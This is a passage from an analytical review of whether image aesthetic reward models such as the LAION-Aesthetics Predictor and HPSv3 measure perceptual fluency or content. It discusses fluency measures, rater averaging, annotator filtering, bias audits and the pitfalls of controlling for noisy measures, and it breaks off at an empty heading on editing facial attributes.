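Because no single property of form captures perceptual fluency, Mayer and Landwehr (2018) proposed four measures, in *Quantifying Visual Aesthetics Based on Processing Fluency Theory*:

- Simplicity is one minus the compression ratio.
- Symmetry is the correlation between one half of the picture and the mirror image of the other half.
- Contrast is the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness.
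- Self-similarity is how closely the balance of coarse and fine detail matches the balance typical of natural scenes, where the strength of detail falls off at a steady rate as it gets finer.

Fluency theory gives a reason for each measure, and an experimenter can see which of them accounts for a result. Using the measures together also helps with the blurred photograph, which gains simplicity but loses contrast, and with the blank field, which has the highest possible simplicity and the lowest possible contrast.

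Each name covers many possible calculations, which can give different answers. In *Aesthetics without semantics*, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) calculated similar properties for 5,684 photographs of natural scenes and compared them with beauty ratings. One measure of contrast, which combined brightness and colour at several scales, correlated with beauty at 0.499. Another, designed to match how people perceive contrast, correlated at −0.004. Two ways of calculating how fast detail falls off gave correlations of 0.155 and −0.117.

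Parraga and colleagues also measured symmetry, using a neural network, and found that it correlated negatively with beauty (−0.270), although many studies have found that people like symmetry. When they looked at the extreme cases, they found that the network rated low-contrast pictures with few visible features as highly symmetrical. Mayer and Landwehr calculate their four measures differently, so these results do not refute those measures. But the results do mean that an experimenter who reports controlling for "contrast" or "symmetry" has to give the exact formula, and should check that the conclusion holds with a different one.

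### Sparsity in a neural network

Dibot and colleagues object more generally that such measures describe only the picture, whereas ease of processing also depends on the viewer. They used VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, as a stand-in for the viewer. Its units are arranged in layers. Early layers respond to edges and small patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as whole faces. Each unit outputs either zero or a positive number.

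Neuroscientists consider a visual system efficient if it represents a picture with a few strongly active cells while the rest stay silent. They call this property sparsity. Dibot and colleagues measured it with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the n activations in a layer sorted from smallest to largest, the index is:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation in position i. The table shows the formula applied to a layer of four units, along with two simpler measures of activity.

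| Activations | Gini index | Active units | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The total is the same in every row, so the three cases would be equally demanding if judged by total activity but very different if judged by the Gini index. Doubling every activation would double the total and leave the index unchanged.

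Dibot and colleagues calculated the index for 15 layers of the network and tested how well it predicted people's ratings in four collections. A formula combining all 15 layers explained 25% of the variation in attractiveness for 827 standardised portraits and 28% for 5,500 more varied ones. It explained 14% of the variation in beauty for 1,563 figurative paintings. It explained 26% of the variation for 500 abstract paintings, but people had rated those for how positive or negative the paintings made them feel, not for beauty.

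According to the fluency theory, sparser activity should go with greater beauty. It did in some layers, but in others it went with less beauty, and the direction sometimes reversed from one layer to the next. Dibot and colleagues accept that this contradicts the original form of the theory. They suggest that fluency may amplify existing feelings, or that alternating between easy and hard processing gives pleasure.

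The formula could give each layer a positive or a negative weight, whichever predicted the ratings best, so a picture with a high predicted rating is not necessarily easy to process. The percentages should therefore be read as the performance of something closer to a beauty predictor with 15 inputs than to a measure of ease. A single layer, which leaves less room for such fitting, explained only 3% to 5% of the variation on average.

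Dibot and colleagues also compared sparsity with what the network's units represented. Summaries of the activations explained only 3% to 4% of the variation for the portraits and figurative paintings, much less than sparsity did. But these summaries reduced each layer to three numbers, and the largest layer had more than three million activations. The researchers mention that other networks, trained directly to predict beauty, explain up to 90%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether content matters less than efficiency. For the abstract paintings, the same summaries explained 46%, and adding sparsity raised this by about one percentage point.

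### Active units and the brain's energy use

Tang and colleagues used a simpler measure, with a different rationale. Active brain cells use more energy than resting ones, and the visual system uses a large share of the brain's energy. If pleasure leads people towards things that take little energy to process, people should like pictures that cause less brain activity.

Tang and colleagues used 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes. In an earlier project, 1,118 people in Canada and the United States had rated how much they enjoyed looking at the pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, with about 50 ratings per picture. The researchers passed each picture through VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and counted the units with an output above zero. Dividing this count by the number of units in the network would give the share of active units and rank the pictures in the same order.

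Pictures that activated more units tended to be less enjoyable, but the rank correlation was only −0.16, which leaves over 97% of the variation in the rankings unexplained. To test whether the relation depended on the network having learned to recognise objects, Tang and colleagues repeated the count with 1,000 untrained networks. These had the same layout but random weights, so their activity could reflect only the pixels and the layout.

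The paper's abstract reports an inverse relation "only in the pretrained model", but its results section also reports a significant negative correlation in 396 of the 1,000 untrained networks. In 18 untrained networks, the correlation was stronger than in the trained one. Training therefore seems to strengthen a relation that often exists without it.

Tang and colleagues then gave each layer its own weight, fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures, and predicted enjoyment of the rest. They did this for the number of active units and for total activation, and repeated the total activation test with another network, ResNet50. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and actual enjoyment.

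| Network and measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, active units | 0.372 | 0.151 to 0.291 |
| VGG19, total activation | 0.397 | 0.216 to 0.317 |
| ResNet50, total activation | 0.313 | 0.174 to 0.309 |

The trained networks did best each time, but for ResNet50 the margin over the best untrained network was only 0.004. Much of the prediction must come from properties that an untrained network also responds to, such as texture and contrast. The number of active units in the trained VGG19 explained 13.3% of the variation in enjoyment but, as in the sparsity study, the fitted weights could be positive for some layers and negative for others.

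To test this in people, Tang and colleagues used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at the same pictures, though one had seen only part of the set. The scans recorded changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity. They added up the response in each of eight visual regions and compared the totals with the online ratings.

Most of the correlations were negative, and all were small. Among four early visual areas, they were −0.039 in V1, −0.029 in V2 and −0.062 in V4, and not significant in V3. The strongest was −0.102, in a region that responds to scenes. The correlation was −0.046 in another scene region, −0.033 in a region that responds to faces and 0.000 in one that responds to objects. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the face region but p = 0.006 for V1, where the correlation was stronger. These results can't both be right with the same number of pictures, so one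 of the figures is probably a misprint. Combining the regions gave predictions that correlated with enjoyment at 0.185, which is about 3% of the variation.

Elsewhere in the brain, including regions linked to thinking about oneself, more activity went with more enjoyment, so Tang and colleagues limit their claim to the visual system. They also note that viewing ordinary scenes briefly may have encouraged people to judge them by how easy they were to process. To show that energy use itself affects liking, they say, an experiment would have to vary it separately from complexity and sparsity. The content of the scenes could also produce the same correlations. If a crowded street causes more activity than an empty beach, and people like beaches for other reasons, activity and enjoyment will be related even if energy use has no effect on enjoyment.

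Neither study compared its network measure with how fast people recognised the pictures or how easy the pictures felt to process. Both judged the measure by how well it predicted liking. If researchers pick the measure that best predicts liking and call it fluency, they will find that liking depends on fluency whether or not it does. A reward model would then appear to measure fluency because it also predicts liking. Researchers can avoid this by setting the layers and weights to predict recognition speed or felt ease on one set of pictures, then comparing the unchanged measure with aesthetic scores on another set.

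### Probability under a generator

Brielmann and Dayan's model and the variational account of facial attractiveness both equate how easily a picture is processed with how probable it is. An image generator can be used to estimate that probability for any kind of picture. Most current generators learn by removing noise added to pictures, and they make smaller errors on pictures that fit the patterns in their training data. The average error, called the loss, can therefore serve as a rough measure of how improbable a picture is.

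Fukiage (2026), in *Do generative priors align with human naturalness perception?*, tested this measure on 25 open image and video generators. A measure of probability that failed to track naturalness would be a poor guide to what people find familiar, though naturalness is not the same as ease or beauty. The test used 140 photographs of faces, shown upright and upside down, and 288 computer-rendered scenes, along with an altered version of each. Fukiage altered the faces by flipping the eyes and mouth in place, and the scenes by swapping shadows or reflections between objects or reversing the lighting on one object. People rated every picture's naturalness from 1 to 5.

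Across separate pictures, the loss hardly tracked naturalness. If it had, higher loss would have gone with greater unnaturalness, giving a clear positive correlation. The median correlation was 0.24 for the original faces, −0.09 for the altered faces, −0.15 for the original scenes and −0.20 for the altered scenes.

Fukiage then compared each altered picture with its original. The increase in loss correlated with the drop in naturalness at a median of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best generators reached 0.84 and 0.64. Flipping the eyes and mouth raised the loss much less when the whole face was upside down, which matches a known effect in human vision. Content and texture otherwise dominate the loss, but they are nearly the same in the original and altered pictures, so subtracting one loss from the other mostly removes their influence.

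The subtraction fails if the alteration changes the amount of detail. Fukiage found that, in five generators that work directly on pixels, more blur, stronger compression damage and lower contrast tended to reduce the loss, although people judged the quality worse. Deleting a shadow also reduced the loss, even though it made the scene physically wrong. Loss therefore has the same weakness as file size had with the blurred photograph, because both fall when detail disappears.

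People's ratings and the generators' loss also differed on some errors. A slight mismatch between the colour of an object and its reflection looked very unnatural to people but barely raised the loss. Fukiage had told the participants what kind of alteration to look for, so the ratings may reflect a deliberate search more than a first impression.

The choice of generator also matters when testing reward models. Stable Diffusion's first version, for example, learned from pictures that the LAION predictor had selected. If an experimenter measured fluency with that generator's loss and it agreed with the LAION score, some of the agreement could come from that selection. Fukiage notes that the study cannot separate general visual statistics from human preferences in the generators' training data. Generators trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are a safer choice. The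 best of these in Fukiage's test still reached a correlation of 0.58 on the faces.

### How the choice of pictures can reverse a result

Even a good measure of processing ease can give misleading results if the test pictures are too similar in quality. Large collections of rated photographs mostly come from websites where people post pictures they are proud of. In the widely used AVA collection, most average ratings lie between 4.5 and 6.5 out of 10, and Parraga and colleagues argue that even its lowest-rated pictures could be considered beautiful.

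They built a collection with more ugly pictures. They began with the 5,684 photographs of natural scenes, chosen to contain no people, animals or man-made objects so that subject matter would influence the ratings less. Forty students then used sliders for colour, contrast, blur and other properties to make some photographs as beautiful as possible and others as ugly as possible. Software randomly applied the uglifying changes to 2,951 more. The full collection had 10,426 pictures, and people online rated each one 100 times on a scale from very ugly to very beautiful.

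The correlation between colourfulness and beauty was +0.200 among the unaltered photographs and −0.224 in the full collection. The students had made pictures ugly both by draining their colour and by making it garish. Few of the original photographs were garish, so they mostly covered the range in which extra colour helps.

The correlation between sharpness and beauty was close to zero in both sets (0.025 and −0.037), but sharpness may still matter. To make pictures ugly, the students had blurred some and oversharpened others. When too little and too much of a property both do harm, the two effects can cancel out in a correlation.

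The size and sign of the correlation depend on how many pictures of each kind a collection contains, so the reversal for colour does not show that the negative correlation is the true one. The students could change only what the sliders controlled, including colour, so the method itself added garish pictures to the collection. However, Parraga and colleagues also found exaggerated colours among the unaltered photographs that people rated as ugly, which suggests that the effect is not just a product of the software.

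The same applies when the ratings come from a reward model. A correlation between fluency and score among polished generated images may not hold for the blurred, cluttered and garish pictures that the model has to filter out of web data. An experimenter needs pictures from the whole range on which developers use the score, and should plot the score against each measure of ease before summarising the relationship in one number. If the score rises and then falls as colourfulness increases, subtracting fluency with a straight-line adjustment will leave some of the effect of colourfulness in the score, and an experimenter could mistake it for a response to content.

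## Checking whose liking the training labels record

If a reward model measures mostly fluency, the cause may be its training labels. Developers usually average many people's ratings, pool many people's choices, or keep only the pairs on which people agree, rather than train on one person's liking. Each of these steps can change what the labels measure.

### What averaging keeps

Suppose that, apart from a constant, a person's rating of a picture is the sum of three independent parts:

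rating = shared taste + private taste + noise

Shared taste is the whole group's common liking for a picture. Private taste is the stable difference between one person's liking and the group's. Noise is whatever would change if that person rated the picture again.

When n people rate the same picture, shared taste is the same in every rating, so averaging leaves it alone. Private taste and noise differ from person to person, so they partly cancel out, and their variance shrinks to 1/n of its original size. If S, P and N are the variances of shared taste, private taste and noise, the proportion of variation in the average ratings that comes from shared taste is:

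S / (S + (P + N)/n)

For example, let shared taste have a variance of 1 and private taste a variance of 3, with no noise.

| People rating each picture | Variation that comes from shared taste |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 97% |

The 100-person average is very reliable, meaning another 100 people from the same group would produce nearly the same numbers. But it omits most of what makes each person like one picture more than another. Shared taste accounts for 0.25 of the variance in one person's ratings, so even a model that predicted shared taste perfectly would correlate with those ratings at only 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

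Pooling people's choices has a similar effect, because a model trained on anonymous preference pairs can learn at most what proportion of people would choose each picture.

Averaging can also increase the apparent importance of fluency. Suppose fluency accounts for half of the shared variance and none of the private variance. It then explains 12.5% of the variation in one person's ratings but about 49% of the variation in the 100-person average. The assumption is plausible for perceptual fluency, because blur and low contrast make a picture harder to see for nearly everyone. However, averaging would magnify a common liking for beaches just as much, and it would average out any fluency that comes from one person's own experience. A reliable label therefore shows that the raters had something in common, but that may not be fluency.

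Averaged ratings reflect the taste that the raters share. If the raters are all photographers, any taste that photographers have in common remains in the average and looks like everyone's taste.

### How much taste people share

To separate private taste from noise, researchers ask the same people to rate the same pictures twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women went by their own taste. Among them, private taste accounted for 74% of the combined private and shared variance for the artworks and 36% for the faces. The figure for art is almost the same as in the worked example. The participants were mostly psychology students in Vienna, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. However, *Consensus and contention in beauty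 judgment* reports that studies commonly trace at least half of the variation in aesthetic judgements to individual taste.

The correlation between two women's ratings of the artworks averaged only about 0.2, but Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how reliable a group's average is, was 0.92. The formula above also gives 0.92 for 47 raters if shared taste makes up 20% of each person's ratings. A developer who saw only the alpha could easily conclude that the raters agreed with each other.

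In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) describe a similar case from their earlier work on pop singing. Listeners agreed very little about which voices they liked, but the average ratings from a German group and an American group correlated highly.

How much taste people share depends on what they are looking at. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of picture. The table gives Bruder and colleagues' recalculation of the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The square of that correlation is roughly the share of the variation in one person's ratings that the others' average can predict.

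| Kind of picture | Correlation with the others' average | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 72% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 36% |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 | 16% |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 | 14% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 10% |

People's repeat ratings were about equally consistent for all five kinds, so careless rating does not explain the differences. Faces and landscapes also produced the most agreement when people had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourite pictures on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). A single score for everyone can therefore predict a person's liking for faces fairly well but can predict little of their liking for art.

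Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter in similar ways to everyone's daily life. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes earlier work by Vessel and Rubin, who argued that people agree about real scenes because they attach similar meanings to them. On that account, shared taste depends largely on content.

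Form contributes too. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used fairly simple visual features to predict how beautiful people found a film from moment to moment. The models also worked for other viewers, though less well for the artistic film *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*. But visual features change along with a film's content, so this result doesn't separate form from content either.

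### How Ma and colleagues made HPSv3's labels

Ma and colleagues filtered the photographs for HPSv3 before annotators chose among them. They began with about five million photographs from the internet. They trained an aesthetic model on 20,000 annotated images, removed the photographs that it scored below 4, and kept the highest-scoring ones in each category. This left about 58,000 photographs, or roughly 1%. Annotators could not choose an unusual photograph if the model had scored it too low to be kept.

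Most of the annotators were young, with 89% aged 18 to 40. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because such people know current fashions, but it means the labels leave out most of what older people like. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) found a sign that age matters. They trained a model to predict individuals' ratings and used it to steer an image generator, and the pictures steered towards younger people's taste had more saturated colours. They conclude that ordinary reward models overfit the tastes of the largest groups of annotators. That is plausible, but they inferred it from their own model's output and did not compare younger and older annotators' labels in the data used to train those reward models.

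Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, with an agreement rate of 80%. To qualify, annotators had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs, chosen at random. If the 80% means that a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would have only a 63% chance of passing. The chance would be 24% for someone who sided with the majority 70% of the time and 96% for someone who did so 90% of the time. The test therefore removes careful people whose taste differs from the artists' as well as careless people.

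Candidates who know there is a right answer may also try to guess what others would choose. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to do that. Average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract art. Annotators who guess at other people's taste would thus give faces nearly the usual ratings, but their ratings of abstract art would be a much less accurate record of liking.

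Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. They do not define confidence, but one of their examples has a confidence of 98% after eight of nine people chose the same image. If a pair passes when at least eight of nine annotators agree, a pair on which 90% of people prefer the same image would pass 77% of the time, and a pair on which people split 60/40 would pass 7% of the time. The filter removes pairs on which people had little preference either way, as well as pairs on which they had strong but opposite preferences.

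Many of the surviving pairs probably have one obviously worse image, because the dataset mixes pictures from early generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, with pictures from much better recent ones. Nearly everyone prefers a clear picture to a garbled one, so such pairs would teach a model more about clarity and visible errors than about differences in taste.

Only 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in the final training set had passed the filter. A separate model had selected another 250,000 from the data behind HPSv2. The remaining 620,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, so HPSv3 probably learned from some contested choices, but without information about who made them.

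Developers can keep disagreement in the labels. *TASTE* (2026), which studied designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, recommends soft labels, which would record a 60/40 split as 0.6. It also defends using one model for everyone. It argues that rival factions among the designers would often produce cycles in the group's preferences, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and it found fewer cycles than chance would produce. But factions can exist without producing cycles. If three designers rank four designs in one order and two rank them in exactly the reverse, the majority's preferences never form a cycle.

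Maerten and colleagues tested how well a single score predicts individuals' ratings, using 5,077 AI-generated images with 15 ratings each. HPSv3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with average ratings and 0.40 with individuals' ratings. A personalised model reached 0.45 for people it had not trained on, after seeing 15 of their ratings. When two people prefer opposite images in a pair, any single score is right for one and wrong for the other, so it is correct 50% of the time. On these pairs, the personalised model was correct 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new people. Some private taste is therefore predictable, but this model captured only a little of it.

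### Whether quick choices favour pleasure

In two examples from Ma and colleagues, annotators took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds to choose, and the fastest took about one second. Museum visitors look at an artwork for about 20 seconds on average (Isik and Vessel, 2019, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*). If Graf and Landwehr's account of interest is right, choices this quick should mostly record pleasure.

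This is an inference from experiments with other tasks, and some evidence is against it. Isik and Vessel cite studies in which people's ratings of scenes shown for 50 milliseconds correlated highly with ratings after longer viewing. The correlation could still be high if ratings changed for only a few pictures, such as the challenging portraits that people liked more after judging them on 20 scales.

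Experimenters could test the inference by giving two groups the same preference pairs. One group would choose immediately, and the other would first write a title for each picture. If quick choices favour pleasure, the second group should more often choose the picture that is harder to process.

### Where the LAION predictor's ratings came from

Taylor and colleagues traced the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor's training ratings to three collections.

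| Collection | Pictures | Raters | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The contest ratings average so many people's scores that little private taste remains. The other two collections have few raters and usually one rating per picture. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings, so its labels may reflect a good deal of their private taste.

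The ratings also measure different things. Contest voters judged each photograph in relation to a theme, while the other raters rated how good each one was in general. Photographs entered under unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to give unpleasant subjects lower scores.

The AVA paper reports that the photographs voters disagreed about most were often unconventional, for example because the photographer had used a technique in a new way. The dataset includes the full spread of votes for this reason, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on averages. A photograph that half the voters loved and half hated therefore got the same label as one that everyone found mediocre.

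### What the audit found

Taylor and colleagues then examined which pictures the predictor scores highly. They compared about 1.2 billion English-captioned LAION images scoring at least 4.5 with the subset scoring at least 6.5. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of the larger set and 52% of the subset. Sites used by independent artists and photographers were more prominent in the subset.

Images with captions that mentioned women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, and those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also overrepresented among the high scores, while those mentioning Jews or Muslims were underrepresented. Perceptual fluency alone seems unlikely to produce these differences. But the audit counted words in captions, so lighting and composition could explain some of the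 differences. A fashion portrait, for example, differs from a news photograph in both, as well as in whom it shows.

The next test used 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. In the European Paintings department, 21% of images scored at least 6, compared with 4% in Asian Art and 0.1% in Islamic Art. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. Taylor and colleagues accept that differences in medium may explain part of the gap, since many of the departments hold mainly three-dimensional objects.

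The last test used 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. WikiArt classifies works by both genre and style, so the groups in the table overlap.

| Group | Works | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 47% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 40% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 35% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 38% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 39% |
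| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2% |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0.3% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | None |

Two French painters of city streets, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, did best. Of their 384 works, 376 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Only 539 cityscapes on WikiArt scored that high. If all 376 works are cityscapes, these two painters account for 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, so the result is weak evidence about cityscapes in general.

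### Explaining the ranking

Fluency may explain these results, since people usually recognise a street or a face faster than they make sense of an abstract painting. Perceptual fluency alone fits them poorly, though. Some of the 4,968 abstract paintings must be simple, symmetrical or high in contrast, yet none scored 6. The museum's Greek and Roman department had the lowest median, 4.29, although museum photographs of vases and statues usually show one clear object against a plain background. Dalí painted recognisable things in sharp detail, but his median of 5.17 was lower than Picasso's 5.51. Fluency fits better if it also includes how easily people make sense of what they see, since a melting watch is hard to make sense of even when it is painted clearly.

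The raters' familiarity with Western photography may also have shaped the ranking. Familiar pictures are easier to process, so this explanation overlaps with fluency, but it implies that raters with other experience would have ranked the pictures differently. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes a study in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. So even a taste most adults share can come from experience.

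The Japanese prints scored highly, which is a problem for this explanation. Taylor and colleagues point out that Western artists have long been fascinated by Eastern art, which may be the reason. But they could have said something similar about almost any non-Western tradition that did well.

Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor scores realistic pictures highly because about 60% of its training images were photographs, and they describe it as closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. Their museum results only partly support this, since 1.5% of European Paintings met the 6.5 threshold but only 0.2% of the Photographs department did. Ma and colleagues likewise found that the predictor strongly favours oil paintings, and the AI-generated images in the training set may have contributed to this bias. The narrow training set could still explain the low scores for abstract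 art, because a predictor trained on few rated abstract paintings has to extrapolate from other kinds of picture.

Averaging alone may explain part of the gap. In Leder and colleagues' data, the variance of shared taste was 0.46 for abstract art and 1.18 for faces, so average ratings would have standard deviations of about 0.68 and 1.09 points on the seven-point scale. If both sets of averages followed a bell curve with the same centre, a fixed threshold two points above it would let through about 3.3% of faces but only 0.16% of abstract works, roughly a 20-fold difference even though people liked the two kinds equally on average. This could help explain why no abstract painting reached 6, but not why abstract paintings had a lower median, because averaging narrows the spread of ratings without moving the centre.

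The audit cannot settle which explanation is right, because Taylor and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the artworks or measure how easy they were to process. The predictor's scores for abstract art might be wrong, or they might accurately reflect its raters' taste. Researchers could train the same linear model twice on the same paintings, once with ratings from people used to abstract art and once with ratings from people who are not. If abstract works scored much higher with the first group's ratings, the raters' experience would explain much of the ranking. If they scored low with both, researchers could check whether abstract paintings that are easier to process score higher than harder ones, as they should if fluency explains the scores.

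## Separating fluency from content in the score

An experimenter with a measure of processing ease, which Taylor and colleagues lacked, can separate fluency from content in two ways. One is to subtract whatever fluency predicts from both the model's scores and human ratings, then check whether the remainders still agree. The other is to edit one attribute of a picture at a time and measure how the score changes.

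### Subtracting fluency from both sides

The first test needs a set of pictures, each with an aesthetic score, an average human rating and a fluency measurement. The experimenter fits a straight line that predicts the score from fluency and records how far each score falls above or below the line, then does the same for the human ratings. The correlation between these two sets of distances is called the partial correlation. If the score and the ratings agree only because both vary with fluency, the partial correlation should be zero.

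That holds only if the fluency measure is perfect. Suppose the score and the ratings each correlate at 0.7 with true fluency and have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Suppose also that the fluency measure has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variation reflects true fluency and half is error. It then correlates with true fluency at √0.5, or about 0.71, and with the score and the ratings at about 0.495 each. The partial correlation is:

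(0.49 − 0.495²) / (1 − 0.495²) = 0.245 / 0.755 ≈ 0.32

Controlling for the measure removes only part of the fluency that the score and the ratings share, and the rest looks like agreement about something beyond fluency. The table shows how this false remainder shrinks as the measure improves, and roughly how many pictures are enough to make it statistically significant.

| Reliability of the fluency measure | False partial correlation | Pictures needed for p < 0.05 |
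|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | – |

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same problem with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlated at 0.49 because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, controlling for the ratings failed to remove the false link 92% of the time.

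More data makes the problem worse, because in a large sample even a small false remainder is statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, the test gave a false positive 76% of the time rather than the intended 5%. Better ratings also make it worse. A derivation in *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* shows that the false partial correlation grows as the other two variables become less noisy. In the example above, if averaging over more raters raised the ratings' correlation with true fluency from 0.7 to 0.9, the false remainder would rise from 0.32 to 0.47.

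Repeating a calculation does not show how well it measures processing ease. A compression program gives the same file size for a picture every time, but file size may still be a poor measure of ease. A blurred photograph, for example, compresses to a small file but can be hard to recognise. To estimate how much of a measure's variation reflects ease, experimenters have to compare it with something independent, such as how quickly people recognise the pictures.

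The opposite mistake is also possible, because a fluency measure may pick up content. Suppose fluency and content are uncorrelated, and the score and the ratings each correlate at 0.5 with both. Controlling for true fluency leaves a partial correlation of 0.33 between the score and the ratings, which here comes from content. But if the measure is an equal mixture of fluency and content, controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of zero. A generator's loss and a recognition network's activity both respond to what a picture shows, so controlling for either could hide a real effect of content.

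Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat fluency as an unobserved cause of several imperfect measures and allow for the error in each. If the reliability is unknown, experimenters can try a range of values and report where the remainder disappears. In the first example, it disappears at an assumed reliability of 0.5, but at 0.7 a partial correlation of 0.22 remains after the correction, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumed value can be justified.

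No published study appears to have regressed a reward model's scores on measures of fluency. The closest is *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), which compares AI and human ratings of creativity in pictures. People and AI models both give higher ratings to more elaborate drawings, so the study also calculates partial correlations that control for edge density, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Edge density measures only how much detail a picture has, so controlling for it would leave most sources of fluency in an aesthetic score.

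As with colourfulness, the result would depend on which pictures are used. Parraga and colleagues found that a measure called contrast energy correlated with beauty at 0.171 in their full collection and at −0.002 among the unaltered photographs. Controlling for it would therefore change the result for the full collection but barely affect it for the unaltered photographs.

Fukiage ran partial correlations in both directions when comparing generators with other predictors of naturalness, and experimenters could do the same with reward models. They could test whether the score still predicts ratings after controlling for fluency, and whether fluency still predicts ratings after controlling for the score. If fluency still does, the reward model has missed some of the fluency that people respond to.

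### What a concept-based predictor depends on

Another approach is to predict ratings from named concepts and examine each concept's weight. Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, did this with CLIP embeddings. For each concept, such as vivid colour, they took the 100 photographs in a collection that people had rated highest for it and the 100 rated lowest, then found the direction in CLIP's embedding space that best separated the two groups. A picture's position along that direction measures how much of the concept it has. The predicted beauty rating is a weighted sum of these positions.

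They also trained a hybrid version, which adds a second prediction made from the whole embedding to capture what the named concepts leave out. The table shows each version's rank correlation with human ratings, or with contest votes for BAID.

| Collection | Largest weights | Among the smallest weights | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADB, photographs | Interesting content, object emphasis, colour | Repetition | 0.697 | 0.745 |
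| PARA, photographs | Composition, light, colour | Content preference | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| LAPIS, artworks | Flower painting, contemporary realism, pop art, realism | Minimalism, abstract art | 0.805 | 0.817 |
| BAID, artworks in online contests | Abstract expressionism, naive art | Fauvism | 0.380 | 0.502 |

Perceptual fluency alone explains these weights poorly. Minimalist works are usually simple, yet minimalism had the lowest weight in LAPIS. In AADB, symmetry counted for less than interesting content, object emphasis or colour. A wider definition of fluency that includes ease of recognition fits LAPIS better, since people can recognise a vase of flowers at once. It doesn't fit BAID, where abstract expressionism had the highest weight. However, BAID's voters were also judging how well a work suited the contest's theme, and the concepts predicted their votes badly.

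The weights are less informative than they look. Each one measures what a concept adds to the others in the sum, so it depends on which others are included. This may be why content ranked first in AADB but made only a moderate contribution in PARA. "Interesting content" is also a human judgement, and people may call a photograph's content interesting because they like the photograph.

Liu and Wagemans predicted human ratings and did not examine any of the seven reward models, but their method would also work on a reward model's scores. Some newer models are already built from readable parts. *VisionReward* (2024) adds up weighted answers to yes-or-no questions about a picture. Some questions are about form, such as whether the image is symmetrical or clear. Others are about whether a human face in it is beautiful, which makes a preference for beautiful faces an explicit part of the score.

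### Editing one attribute of a face

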